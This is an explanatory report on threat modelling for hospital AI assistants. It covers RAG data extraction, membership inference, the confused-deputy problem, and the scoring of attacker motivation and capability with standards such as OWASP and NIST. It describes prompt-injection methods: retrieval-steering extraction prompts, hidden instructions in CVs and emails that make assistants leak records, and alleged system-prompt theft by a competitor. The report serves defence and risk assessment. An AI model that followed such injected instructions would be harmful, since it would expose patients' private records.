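# Threat modelling for public-facing AI applications against motivated data extraction

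## What the applications are and who might take data from them

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might try to reach it, by what routes, and which controls address each route. Engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software. They now also need them for applications that let people ask questions in everyday language and get answers from an organisation's private records. These applications connect the records to a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it.

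Some of these applications are internal tools, meant only for the organisation's staff. Others are public-facing, so people outside the organisation can use them, with or without an account. Either kind can suffer data extraction, in which someone gets the application to reveal information that its user is not entitled to see. Security costs money and makes software less convenient, so organisations have reason to ask who would attack and how hard they would try. They may decide that a tool for trusted staff needs less protection than a service open to the whole internet. Whether that is safe matters a good deal in health care, finance, law and government, where both kinds of application can have access to the same records.

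Hospitals already run both kinds. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system in Connecticut, offers patients an assistant called PatientGPT. According to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), it explains lab results in plain language and answers health questions from the patient's own medical record. HealthTech (2026) reported in August that Hartford was on track to invite more than a million adults to try it by the end of the year. For staff, Stanford's hospitals built ChatEHR, a chat window inside their electronic health record system. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. About three months later, 1,075 people had taken the training and become routine users, and the tool had served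 23,000 sessions.

A hypothetical hospital has two assistants connected to the same set of patient records. Signed-in staff use one to ask about the patients they treat. The other is on the hospital's website, where anyone can use it without an account. It answers general questions, and a visitor who confirms her identity in the chat can also ask about her own appointments and test results. Access without an account is realistic. *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an assistant that books appointments by text message without requiring patients to log in to a portal.

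### One question, step by step

Suppose a visitor asks the hospital's public assistant when her scan is and whether she can eat beforehand. The question itself is private because it reveals to the hospital, and to any company that runs the chat window for it, that a particular person is about to have a scan.

The application puts a system prompt in front of the user's question before sending both to the model. This is a block of standing instructions, written by the developer and hidden from the user, that sets out the assistant's role and limits. It should contain no patient data, but developers can leave passwords or access keys in it. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) warns that an attacker can often get the model to repeat these credentials.

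The hospital built its assistant with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which the application looks up relevant documents in a knowledge base and gives them to the model along with the question. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the lookup into steps. Software turns the question, q, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same for every document in the knowledge base, D, and stores the results. A retriever then compares the embeddings and picks the k documents closest in meaning to the question, a set written D_q. Unless the developers add a permission check, the retriever does not check whether the person asking may read those documents, so by default it can retrieve private data from anywhere in the knowledge base.

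The harm from a leak depends on what data the developers gave the application. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes a patient-portal assistant that pairs each question with triage protocols, care-routing instructions and national nursing guidelines. Leaking those would not expose patients' information. Arzanipour and colleagues consider a knowledge base that does include patient records, along with notes by medical staff.

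Next the application joins the question q and the retrieved documents D_q into one text, and the model G writes its answer, y = G(q, D_q). Anything in D_q can appear in y, even if nobody intends it. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that is asked about common side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details from a patient's confidential file. They describe a deliberate attack as combining a topic that steers the retriever towards the wanted documents with a demand that the model reproduce what it has received. By their definition, the attack succeeds when the answer's similarity to a retrieved document passes a set threshold. Researchers have measured how often such attacks work.

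When a clinician opens ChatEHR on a patient's chart, the application instead loads that patient's record into the text the model reads, limited to the dates and data types the clinician selects. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that the chat window inherits the clinician's sign-in and choice of patient from the record system. The loaded text therefore covers one person's history, though it may span many years.

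The date of the visitor's scan is not in any leaflet, so the model needs a tool (a function in other software that it can call) to look it up in the appointments system. The lookup runs under an account, and that account's permissions determine which appointments the model can read. If the developers gave the assistant an account that can read every patient's appointments, the model can read them all while talking to a stranger.

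The answer a visitor receives can reveal information about the knowledge base even if it quotes nothing. For example, it could reveal that someone's file is among a hospital's cancer records, which is itself medical information. Arzanipour and colleagues define this risk, called membership inference, as a game. A coin toss decides whether a certain document is in the knowledge base. The attacker asks a question, sees the answer and guesses whether the document is there. The application protects against membership inference only if no attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

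Finally, logs that keep questions and answers in full are another copy of the private data, within reach of administrators, analysts and any outside firm that runs the monitoring. Stanford's team stores and analyses ChatEHR sessions to find out what clinicians ask, how they rate the replies and how often the summaries contain errors, and researchers study an anonymised version.

### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

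Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes the everyday version, in which customers get a shop's service assistant to abandon its role so they can use it as a free general-purpose assistant. The injection is indirect if it arrives in content that the model reads, and the attacker may then never use the application. For instance, a job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's screening model to approve the CV.

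In the hypothetical hospital, an indirect injection could sit in a referral letter, a form that a patient uploads, or records from elsewhere. Shah and colleagues report that more than half of ChatEHR sessions drew on data from external health information exchanges, through which hospitals share records. The figure doesn't imply an attack, but it shows how much of the text given to an internal tool's model can originate outside the organisation.

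*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses a comparison with an older fault to explain why the problem is hard to fix. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the piece in December 2025. SQL is a language in which software gives commands to databases. A badly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form directly into such a command. A visitor who types part of a command where a name should go can get the database to run it, and may be able to copy or alter everything inside. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine cannot treat any of that text as an instruction.

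A language model makes no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the question and the retrieved documents as one run of text, and only predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark off the untrusted parts or scan for suspicious content. David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder, but they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. Lists of forbidden phrases are particularly unreliable, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

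David C concludes only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. The argument is about how models work in general and includes no success rate for attacks on any particular application. Some applications may resist nearly every attempt. Still, the argument removes the grounds for treating a model's refusal as a permission check. An instruction to refuse is a control inside the model, meaning a safeguard that relies on the model's own behaviour. A permission check is a control outside the model, because ordinary software enforces it whatever the model outputs.

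David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with high privileges that a less privileged user can induce to act on their behalf. The public assistant with access to every appointment is one. The visitor isn't allowed to read the appointments system, but the assistant's account is, so the visitor only has to influence what the assistant looks up. Brauchler gives a financial example, in which a model built to compare records can read several customers' data at once, although the ordinary interface would not let one customer see another's file.

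David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable, unlike a conventional confused deputy, which engineers can repair. He therefore recommends limiting the damage a model can do, and choosing another technology where the remaining risk is too great. One rule of thumb in the NCSC piece comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would also reduce the staff assistant's privileges every time it read a letter from another clinic. Brauchler had reached much the same position in February 2024, advising designers to treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny an attacker.

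### The parts of a threat model

This report focuses on protecting the data an application holds or can reach: the knowledge base, the records behind its tools, the system prompt and the logs. Attackers can also try to recover text that a model memorised during training, a risk that *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) traces partly to organisations that train models further on their own files. They can also copy a model by asking it many questions and training another on the answers. Both attacks target the model rather than the records connected to it.

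Some routes to the records bypass the model. Moia and colleagues, who reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, stress that these applications also have the weaknesses of ordinary software, and they cite a fault in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed users' names and payment details. To find all the routes, an analyst usually starts by drawing a diagram. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one for a health assistant, with five entities (people or outside systems), seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three flows between them. They then checked the elements against STRIDE, a standard list of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

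They also drew trust boundaries, which are lines between zones that the analyst trusts to different degrees. Analysts closely examine data that crosses a line but generally don't examine the components inside it separately, so the line's position affects what they check. An analyst who draws it around the hospital's staff as well as its servers will spend little time on what the staff type.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram uses one box for all users, whether patients or doctors. STRIDE does not separate them either. It classifies threats by what happens to the system and does not cover why someone would attack it or what they would need. Attacker motivation is what the attacker gains from success, and therefore how much effort they will make. Attacker capability is the skill, money, time, tools and access available to the attacker. Both are relevant to control depth, which is the number of independent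 controls between an attacker and the data and the strength of each.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sorts attackers primarily by motivation and discusses their sophistication separately. This seems right, because an attacker's motive is often a poor guide to their skill. A criminal with money can do without skill because illegal markets sell tools and services. Sophisticated attackers sometimes use common tools, which work well enough and make it harder to identify who was responsible. A man who wants to know which clinic his former wife attends may have no technical skill, but he has a strong motive and knows personal details such as her date of birth.

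That kind of prior knowledge counts as a capability, and against a RAG application it may help an attacker as much as skill does. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can see the model's internals and whether they already know something about the documents or training data. They call attackers who can see the internals "insiders". A nurse who misuses the staff assistant is not an insider in this sense, because she sees only questions and answers, as a member of the public would. However, she has a valid sign-in and knows who is on the ward.

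David C expects that an attacker will usually also need time to refine an attack over several attempts. This makes the query budget important, which is the number of questions an attacker can ask an application before someone stops them or they give up.

### Who might attack

Curious users are probably the most numerous. They want amusement, a free assistant or a screenshot to post, and most will presumably lose interest quickly. The exploits they report need checking. Fast Company found that viral posts about the McDonald's assistant writing software were probably fraudulent, and Chipotle said that a similar post about its own assistant was doctored. Users did get past the restrictions on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, between late 2025 and early 2026.

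Fraudsters want details that help them impersonate someone or make a scam convincing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that thieves sell medical and financial information or use it in further crimes. A single patient's record may be worth the effort. If the public assistant confirms identity by asking for personal details, a fraudster who already has some of them has a better chance of passing the check.

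Two American lawsuits suggest that competitors want a company's own design rather than anyone's medical records. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI platform that answers medical questions for clinicians, filed both. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections over many months to learn how the platform worked. Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) adds the allegation that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on non-medical use. OpenEvidence then sued another company, Doximity. According to a summary by the law firm Troutman (2025), it alleged that a competitor posed as a medical professional and tried to trick the model into disclosing its system prompt, which OpenEvidence called its "crown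 jewels". Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported that the two companies settled in October 2026. These are one side's allegations, but both describe an attacker who gained access as an apparently legitimate user by claiming to work in medicine.

Organised criminal groups have planning and support staff as well as technical specialists, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and can attack large numbers of victims. They are likely to want records in bulk, to sell or use for extortion. An assistant that reveals one record at a time interests them mainly if they can automate the questions.

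A state service may instead want a single record about a particular person, such as a minister's diagnosis, and it can wait to get it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists espionage against individuals among the activities of state-sponsored attackers, and describes these attackers as frequently the most sophisticated, with dedicated people and resources.

Employees are harder to classify. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives discontent as their usual motive and considers them particularly dangerous because they already have access to internal networks. It also says that they may have links to any of the other types of attacker, which suggests that "insider" describes a person's position more than their motive. For example, a clerk may take data out of curiosity about a neighbour or because a fraudster has paid for it. Careless employees fall outside the Centre's definition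 of an attacker, which requires malicious intent, but they may give an outsider access by losing a password or asking the staff assistant to summarise a letter that contains a prompt injection.

### What the designers of the two assistants assume

Both hospital assistants draw on the same records, but their designers tend to start from different assumptions about the user, often without writing them down.

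| | Staff assistant | Public assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | An employee whom the hospital has vetted and signed in | Anyone, perhaps under a false name |
| Why they ask | To do their job | Usually for help, occasionally to cause trouble |
| What they may see | The records of many patients | General information and, at most, their own record |
| How many questions are normal | As many as the work requires | A handful per visit |
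| What the model reads | Text from the hospital's own systems, which is safe | Text from strangers, which may be hostile, and hospital documents, which are safe |
| What deters misuse | A name in the logs, and a job to lose | Very little beyond a blocked session |

ChatEHR illustrates some of the left-hand column. Users watch a training video before they start, then sign in through the record system, and the application logs their sessions. Shah and colleagues report that the video covered the tool's main features, tips for writing prompts and the need to check the model's output before relying on it for decisions, so its warnings are for honest users who might be misled by the model's mistakes.

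Many real services don't fit neatly into either column. PatientGPT is open to a large part of Connecticut's population, yet Hartford knows who each patient is and holds their record. OpenEvidence restricted its platform to medical professionals, but says a rival got in by claiming to be one. Any method for scoring the two hospital assistants must also handle services like these.

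## Methods for turning motivation and capability into a required level of control

The designers of the two hospital assistants hold different views of their users, and a threat model should turn those views into decisions about controls. Security engineers have several methods for this, but they developed most of them for other systems, such as factory equipment and government networks. The one method that comes from AI is meant to protect the models themselves rather than the records behind them. All of these methods start from assumptions. A hospital can use them to work out what it would need if a certain kind of attacker turned up, but they contain no evidence about how often that happens.

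### Levels defined by the attacker

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, waterworks and production lines. One part, *System security requirements and security levels* (IEC, 2013), defines four security levels, and IEC explains that each one corresponds to a required set of countermeasures. What separates the levels is the attacker that a system at each level should withstand. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, summarises them like this:

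| Level | Target | Skills | Motivation | Means | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or coincidental violations | None | None (mistakes) | Unintentional | An individual |
| SL2 | Cybercriminal or hacker | Generic | Low | Simple | Low: an isolated individual |
| SL3 | Hacktivist or terrorist | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate | A sophisticated attack | Moderate: a hacker group |
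| SL4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial systems | High | A sophisticated campaign | Extended: multidisciplinary teams |

PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* adds a level 0, for systems that need no protection.

Controls get stricter as the level rises, as the sign-in requirements in O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* show. Every level requires the system to identify its human users. Only the upper levels require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) for people who connect over untrusted networks. The strictest requirement extends this to all networks, including the organisation's own.

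The designer of the staff assistant assumes that staff may make mistakes but will not attack, which roughly corresponds to SL1. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), published by ISCI, which runs a certification programme based on the standard, recommends more than SL1, at least for off-the-shelf industrial products, because SL1 does not address intentional attacks. By that reasoning, a hospital that expects even one employee to deliberately look up a neighbour needs more than SL1.

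The table is hard to apply to an attacker whose attributes don't rise together. The man looking for the clinic his former wife attends has the motivation of the bottom row and the skills of the top one. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of the American non-profit MITRE acknowledge the same difficulty in their own method, *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* They write that many adversaries show a mixture of levels and that organisations differ in how they account for them. A hospital that went by the man's highest attribute would end up with very different controls from one that went by his lowest.

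The AI precedent is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, an American research institute, on how developers could prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It then defines five security levels (SLs). *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes SL1 as stopping amateurs, SL3 as dealing with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as meant for an organisation that is a priority target of a nation state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun turning the top level into detailed requirements. RAND's levels are unrelated to those in IEC 62443,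 which are also abbreviated SL.

RAND's scale puts insiders alongside organised crime, so a developer who prepares only for amateurs is unprepared for attacks by its own staff. The staff assistant's designer assumes nearly the opposite.

Weights are an imperfect comparison for patient records because they are a digital artefact that a developer can isolate, whereas a hospital keeps records so that people can read them. A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers something more similar: research know-how, some of which, like a diagnosis, a person can give away in a brief conversation. The report matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker and calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes what an organisation would probably need against a given attacker and leaves the organisation to decide which attacker to defend against.

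### Grading the difficulty of the attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories test security products against written claims. It grades attacks by their difficulty, which it calls attack potential. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapts this grading to physical devices. It lists the factors: the time an attack takes, the expertise and knowledge of the product it requires, access to samples, equipment, and the window of opportunity. The evaluator assigns points for each factor, and the total indicates the grade, with higher totals for harder attacks.

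Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) bases the depth of testing on the grade of attacker that the product must resist: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The developer uses a threat profile from a separate risk assessment to choose the grade. The evaluator then looks for weaknesses and works out whether an attacker of that grade could exploit them. For the two lowest levels of analysis, the evaluator needs to know the flaws that appear in security mailing lists and bulletins. For the three highest, the search also covers conference papers and university theses. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit.

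Motivation is not one of the factors, so it can affect the result only through the threat profile. Once the developer has chosen a grade, the evaluator considers only what an attack would take. This is awkward for the hospital, because on these factors a nurse's misuse of the staff assistant is probably easier than a stranger's attack on the public one. The nurse needs a few minutes, no equipment and no expertise, and she already has a sign-in and knows how the tool behaves. The stranger has to learn how the public assistant behaves from outside.

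The methodology also requires evaluators to reconsider a known weakness they had set aside as too hard to exploit if new technology has made the attack much easier. They must do the same when two products work together, because a weakness that was harmless in one may be exploitable in the combination. For instance, an evaluator may have judged an operating system safe on the assumption that a certain service was switched off, and the combined product may switch it on. Connecting a language model to a hospital's record system is a change of this kind, because an earlier review may have assumed that only trained people would search the records, one patient at a time.

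### Capability, intent and targeting

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, takes a broader view. For deliberate threats, an organisation estimates how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, then combines the two. It typically bases the estimate on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Each is rated from very low to very high, using the numbers 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, or ranges out of 100 for finer scoring.

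Capability combines expertise, resources and opportunity. An adversary at the lowest level has very little of any of them. At the middle level, an adversary can carry out several successful attacks, and at the highest level, an adversary can create opportunities for continuous, coordinated ones.

The lowest grade on the intent scale describes adversaries who want to disrupt or deface computer systems and do not care whether anyone notices. Adversaries at the next grade want sensitive information and also do not care about detection. At the moderate grade, they want specific information, establish a foothold in the organisation's systems and try to stay hidden. Adversaries at the top two grades want to undermine or destroy part of the organisation's core mission.

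Targeting measures how selective and persistent the adversary is. At the low end, the adversary may have no particular organisation in mind. In the middle, they use public information to pick out valuable organisations. At the high end, they carry out reconnaissance on named employees, suppliers and partners.

On these scales the former husband scores very low for capability (0). His targeting is at least moderate (5), since he wants one specific record and will keep trying. His intent is low or moderate (2 or 5), because he does not want to damage the hospital, however badly he wants the record. NIST grades intent mainly by the harm an adversary means to do to the organisation and by how carefully they hide. That makes sense for a government agency worried about sabotage, but it measures attacker motivation poorly, so a hospital that used the scale unchanged would give a low score to a person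 who might endanger a patient's life.

### Scoring the two assistants

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, has a Risk Rating Methodology that produces a single severity for each weakness. The formula is Risk = Likelihood × Impact. In practice the analyst multiplies nothing. The analyst averages eight scores to get the likelihood, averages another set to get the impact, and looks up the combination in a table. These are the scales for likelihood:

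| Factor | Options and scores |
|---|---|
| *Threat agent* | |
| Skill level | None 1; some 3; advanced computer user 5; networking and programming 6; penetration testing 9 |
| Motive | Low or no reward 1; possible reward 4; high reward 9 |
| Opportunity | Full access or costly resources needed 0; special access or resources needed 4; some needed 7; none needed 9 |
| Size of group | Developers or system administrators 2; intranet users 4; partners 5; signed-in users 6; anyone on the internet 9 |
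| *Vulnerability* | |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1; difficult 3; easy 7; automated tools available 9 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1; difficult 3; easy 5; automated tools available 9 |
| Awareness | Unknown 1; hidden 4; obvious 6; public knowledge 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection in the application 1; logged and reviewed 3; logged without review 8; not logged 9 |

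An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

Suppose both hospital assistants are confused deputies, with accounts that can read every patient's record. The scores below are illustrative judgements. The first two columns follow the designers' assumptions about who is asking. In the third column, the hospital lets the staff assistant read incoming email, including messages from outsiders.

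| | Staff assistant | Public assistant | Staff assistant reading outside email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Curious employee | Fraudster | Fraudster who sends an email |
| Skill level | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Motive | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Size of group | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Awareness | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Intrusion detection | 3 | 8 | 3 |
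| Total | 23 | 57 | 41 |
| Likelihood (total ÷ 8) | 2.875, low | 7.125, high | 5.125, medium |
| Business impact | 6.5, high | 6.5, high | 6.5, high |
| Severity | Medium | Critical | High |

The employee has no technical skill, needs a staff sign-in and gains little. The hospital also reviews the logs. The fraudster expects a high reward and needs only enough personal details to pass the public assistant's identity check. Prompt injection methods are publicly known, and nobody reads the public assistant's logs.

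Impact is the same in every case because the records are the same. OWASP recommends scoring business impact rather than technical impact when the analyst knows enough to judge it. The four business impact scores here average 6.5: 3 for a minor effect on annual profit, 9 for damage to the hospital's brand, 7 for a high-profile breach of the rules, and 7 for exposing thousands of people.

Once the staff assistant reads outside email, a stranger can attack it by indirect prompt injection, for example with an instruction that makes the model fetch records and include them in a reply. The four threat-agent scores then match those of the public assistant, even though the staff have not changed. The likelihood stays lower only because the stranger cannot see the staff tool to experiment on it and because someone reviews its logs.

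A single judgement can affect the severity just as much. If the analyst decides that an employee might get some reward, perhaps from a fraudster who pays for records, the motive score rises from 1 to 4. This raises the average from 2.875 to 3.25, which makes likelihood medium and severity high, the same as for the version that reads outside email. A larger change in another score may leave the severity unchanged. If nobody reviewed the logs of the email-reading assistant, its intrusion detection score would rise from 3 to 8, but likelihood would stay medium because the average would only reach 5.75.

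The first column breaks OWASP's rule to score the worst-case threat agent. A bribed employee scores 9 for motive, which gives 3.875. OWASP notes that an insider may be a much more likely attacker than an anonymous outsider, depending on the circumstances. But its scale for group size lowers insiders' scores, since intranet users can never score more than 4.

### Is motive guesswork, and can the scores be averaged?

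Nobody at the hospital knows what each employee could gain from a record, so the motive score is arguably a guess. One way to check how much the ratings depend on it is to leave it out and average the remaining seven scores. The average is then 6.86 for the public assistant and 4.57 for the staff assistant that reads email, and neither changes band. The original staff assistant averages 3.14 and moves from low to medium. Its low rating therefore depended on the assumption that staff have nothing to gain, for which the hospital had the least evidence. NIST recommends showing this kind of uncertainty, for example by giving a range instead of one value.

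The objection to averaging is more serious. The scores are ordinal, so 9 means more than 4, but not by any defined amount. According to a University of Oslo (2021) lecture on risk scales, if the arithmetic is not well defined, someone has to check empirically that the calculation is useful. The lecture gives OWASP's method as an example. If OWASP had assigned 5 instead of 4 to attacks that need special access or resources, the options would still be in the same order, but the staff assistant's average would be exactly 3 and its likelihood medium.

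Averaging also lets high scores on some factors offset low scores that should rule an attack out. If an attack is practically impossible to discover, only theoretically exploitable and unknown to anyone, but every other factor gets its maximum score, the total is 48 and the average is 6, which counts as a high likelihood. In the technical impact scores, averaging lets low scores offset a severe loss. A thief who copies every record without leaving a trace, and neither corrupts data nor interrupts the service, scores 9, 9, 1 and 1. The average is 5, so the loss of the entire database counts as a medium impact.

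People have long argued over the skill scale. OWASP's *Talk:How to value the real risk* contains a complaint that the scale is backwards. Anyone can carry out an attack that needs only one click, so its likelihood should be rated highest, yet an analyst who considers the attackers unskilled enters a score of only 1. This matters for language models because some attacks on them need only ordinary English. OWASP now warns readers about the debate, refuses further edits on the subject and directs readers to more mature methods, including NIST's.

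OWASP defends the numbers as a way to help an analyst reach a sensible result. It accepts reviewing the factors without doing the arithmetic, and it advises organisations to adjust the weights until the ratings match those of a team of experts. That would make the scores consistent with expert opinion, but they would be accurate about attacks only if the experts were, and few people have long experience of attacks on hospital assistants. The scores still seem useful for recording assumptions and for comparing an application before and after a change, such as the addition of email, but they are too fragile for a hospital to choose its controls based on the difference between 2.875 and 3.

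### When an attack pays

Economists offer a way to avoid scoring motive at all for attackers who want money. An attack is worth making if

v × R > c × Q + F

where v is the value of a record to the attacker, R the number of records obtained, c the cost of a query, Q the number of queries and F the fixed cost of preparing the attack. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, puts the general condition as an expected gain greater than cost. The gain must be an average over all attempts, including failures, and the cost must include finding victims and turning what was stolen into money. Herley works at Microsoft Research.

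The following figures are invented, and experiments give a better idea of real query counts. Suppose a fraudster can sell a record for $5 and gets one for every 100 questions put to the public assistant. Each question then earns 5 cents on average. A script costs $500 to prepare and 2 cents per question to run, which leaves 3 cents per question, so the fraudster breaks even after about 16,700 questions. If the hospital can hold the fraudster to a query budget of 1,000, the attack brings in $50, costs $520 and isn't worth starting. If a person has to type the questions at 10 cents each, the attack loses money however long it goes on. The required level of control therefore depends heavily on how cheap automated attackers have become, which field observations can help estimate.

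The cap of 1,000 questions does not protect a particular record if it is valuable enough. If someone will pay $20,000 for a minister's diagnosis, an attacker can spend $5,000 on preparation, ask 300 carefully composed questions at $2 each, and still make $14,400.

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) adds the risk of punishment. The expected profit from one theft is the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the penalty. The paper treats insiders as easier to model than outsiders because an insider typically commits one crime against one target. Suppose a fraudster offers a clerk $500 for a record that the staff assistant will certainly produce. If the clerk has a 1 in 50 chance of losing a job worth $40,000 to her, her expected loss is $800 and she should refuse. If the hospital stops reading its logs and the chance falls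 to 1 in 200, her expected loss is $200 and the offer is worth taking. Reviewing logs may therefore protect the staff assistant more than any safeguard built into its language model.

Outsiders are harder to model because they can use one method against many organisations. Schechter and Smith studied packaged systems, which many organisations install in the same form. They argue that an organisation is not safe just because an attack would cost more than its own data is worth, since the thief also gains from every other organisation with the same software. If seventeen hospitals bought the same public assistant and each allowed 1,000 questions, the fraudster in the example could ask 17,000 and make a profit of $10, even though attacking any one hospital alone would not be worthwhile.

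They also calculate what a secret attack method is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. Let x be the expected profit from each theft and d the chance that a theft exposes the method and leads defenders to fix the weakness. The thief gets x from the first theft, (1 − d)x on average from the second, (1 − d)²x from the third, and so on, which sums to x/d. If x is $100 and d is 5%, the method is worth $2,000. If hospitals raise d to 10% by sharing reports of attacks, its value falls to $1,000.

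This result assumes that defenders fix a weakness once the method that exploits it is exposed. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, a hospital can block one wording and the thief may succeed with another. Information sharing would then reduce the value of a method by less than the formula suggests. A fix outside the model, such as restricting what the assistant's account can read, would fit the assumption much better.

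### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. A scalable attack, such as a fraudulent email sent to a million addresses, costs almost the same however many people it targets. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people. The attacker therefore needs victims worth much more than average, and needs to be able to tell who they are.

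The distinction helps to explain why most people escape harm despite poor security. An attack that works on one person can still lose money when tried on many. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a password based on a dog's name. Knowing the name might occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

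In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calculates how hard it is for an attacker to find people worth attacking. Let d now stand for the fraction of people worth attacking, and T for the fraction of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to profit. The attacker needs a visible sign that is at least T/d times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. If 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. For comparison, after decades of development, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive in a woman with breast cancer as in one without it.

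Herley concludes that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks, and that defenders should choose which risks to neglect from among the targeted ones. His argument also suggests that adding a cost for each victim can make a scalable attack unprofitable. An identity check for each patient does this at the public assistant. Decoys could also help. Herley proposes fake bank accounts that waste an attacker's effort, and a hospital might plant fictitious patient records that no honest user would request.

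However, the argument is less reassuring for a hospital than for an ordinary internet user. Someone who wants a minister's diagnosis or a former wife's appointments already knows whose record to look for. A fraudster who wants records in bulk does not have to find a wealthy individual among millions either, because the hospital keeps the records in one place and is easy to identify.

Herley considers only attackers who want money, and much of the protection he describes comes from how hard it is to turn access into cash. For instance, banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. This protection doesn't apply to someone who only wants to read a patient's diagnosis, because they succeed as soon as they see it, and the hospital can't make it private again.

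The effort an attacker needs per victim may also be falling. Herley's examples of work that doesn't scale include finding out where someone went to school to answer a security question, and a language model could plausibly do much of that. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. If so, some attacks that defenders could once neglect will become scalable, and the Common Criteria rule about reopening old findings would apply.

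### Proportionate controls or the strongest attacker

The case for proportionate controls starts from finite budgets. American federal policy, as NIST quotes it, defines adequate security as "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm" from misuse of information. Herley argues that if a system is secure only when it withstands every attack, partial measures have no value and a defender has no basis for choosing between them. Not everyone can face a determined attacker either, since two billion internet users and two million attackers would mean a thousand users for each attacker.

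Some evidence for proportionality comes from outside AI. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 industrial control devices connected to the internet. Researchers had warned for nearly a decade that attackers would exploit such devices, but the predicted attacks had not happened by 2020, even as the number of vulnerable devices grew. A weakness can go unexploited for years if nobody profits from using it. This is less reassuring for applications that hold medical records, because those records can be sold, while industrial controllers are hard to make money from.

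The opposing tradition goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. His principle concerns only what the attacker knows, but later engineers extended it to what the attacker can do. Herley, who disagrees with the extended principle, summarises it in his slides on the targeted attacker as the assumption that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and adapts to it. On this view, a defence has not been shown to work if it has held only because nobody competent has tried to break it.

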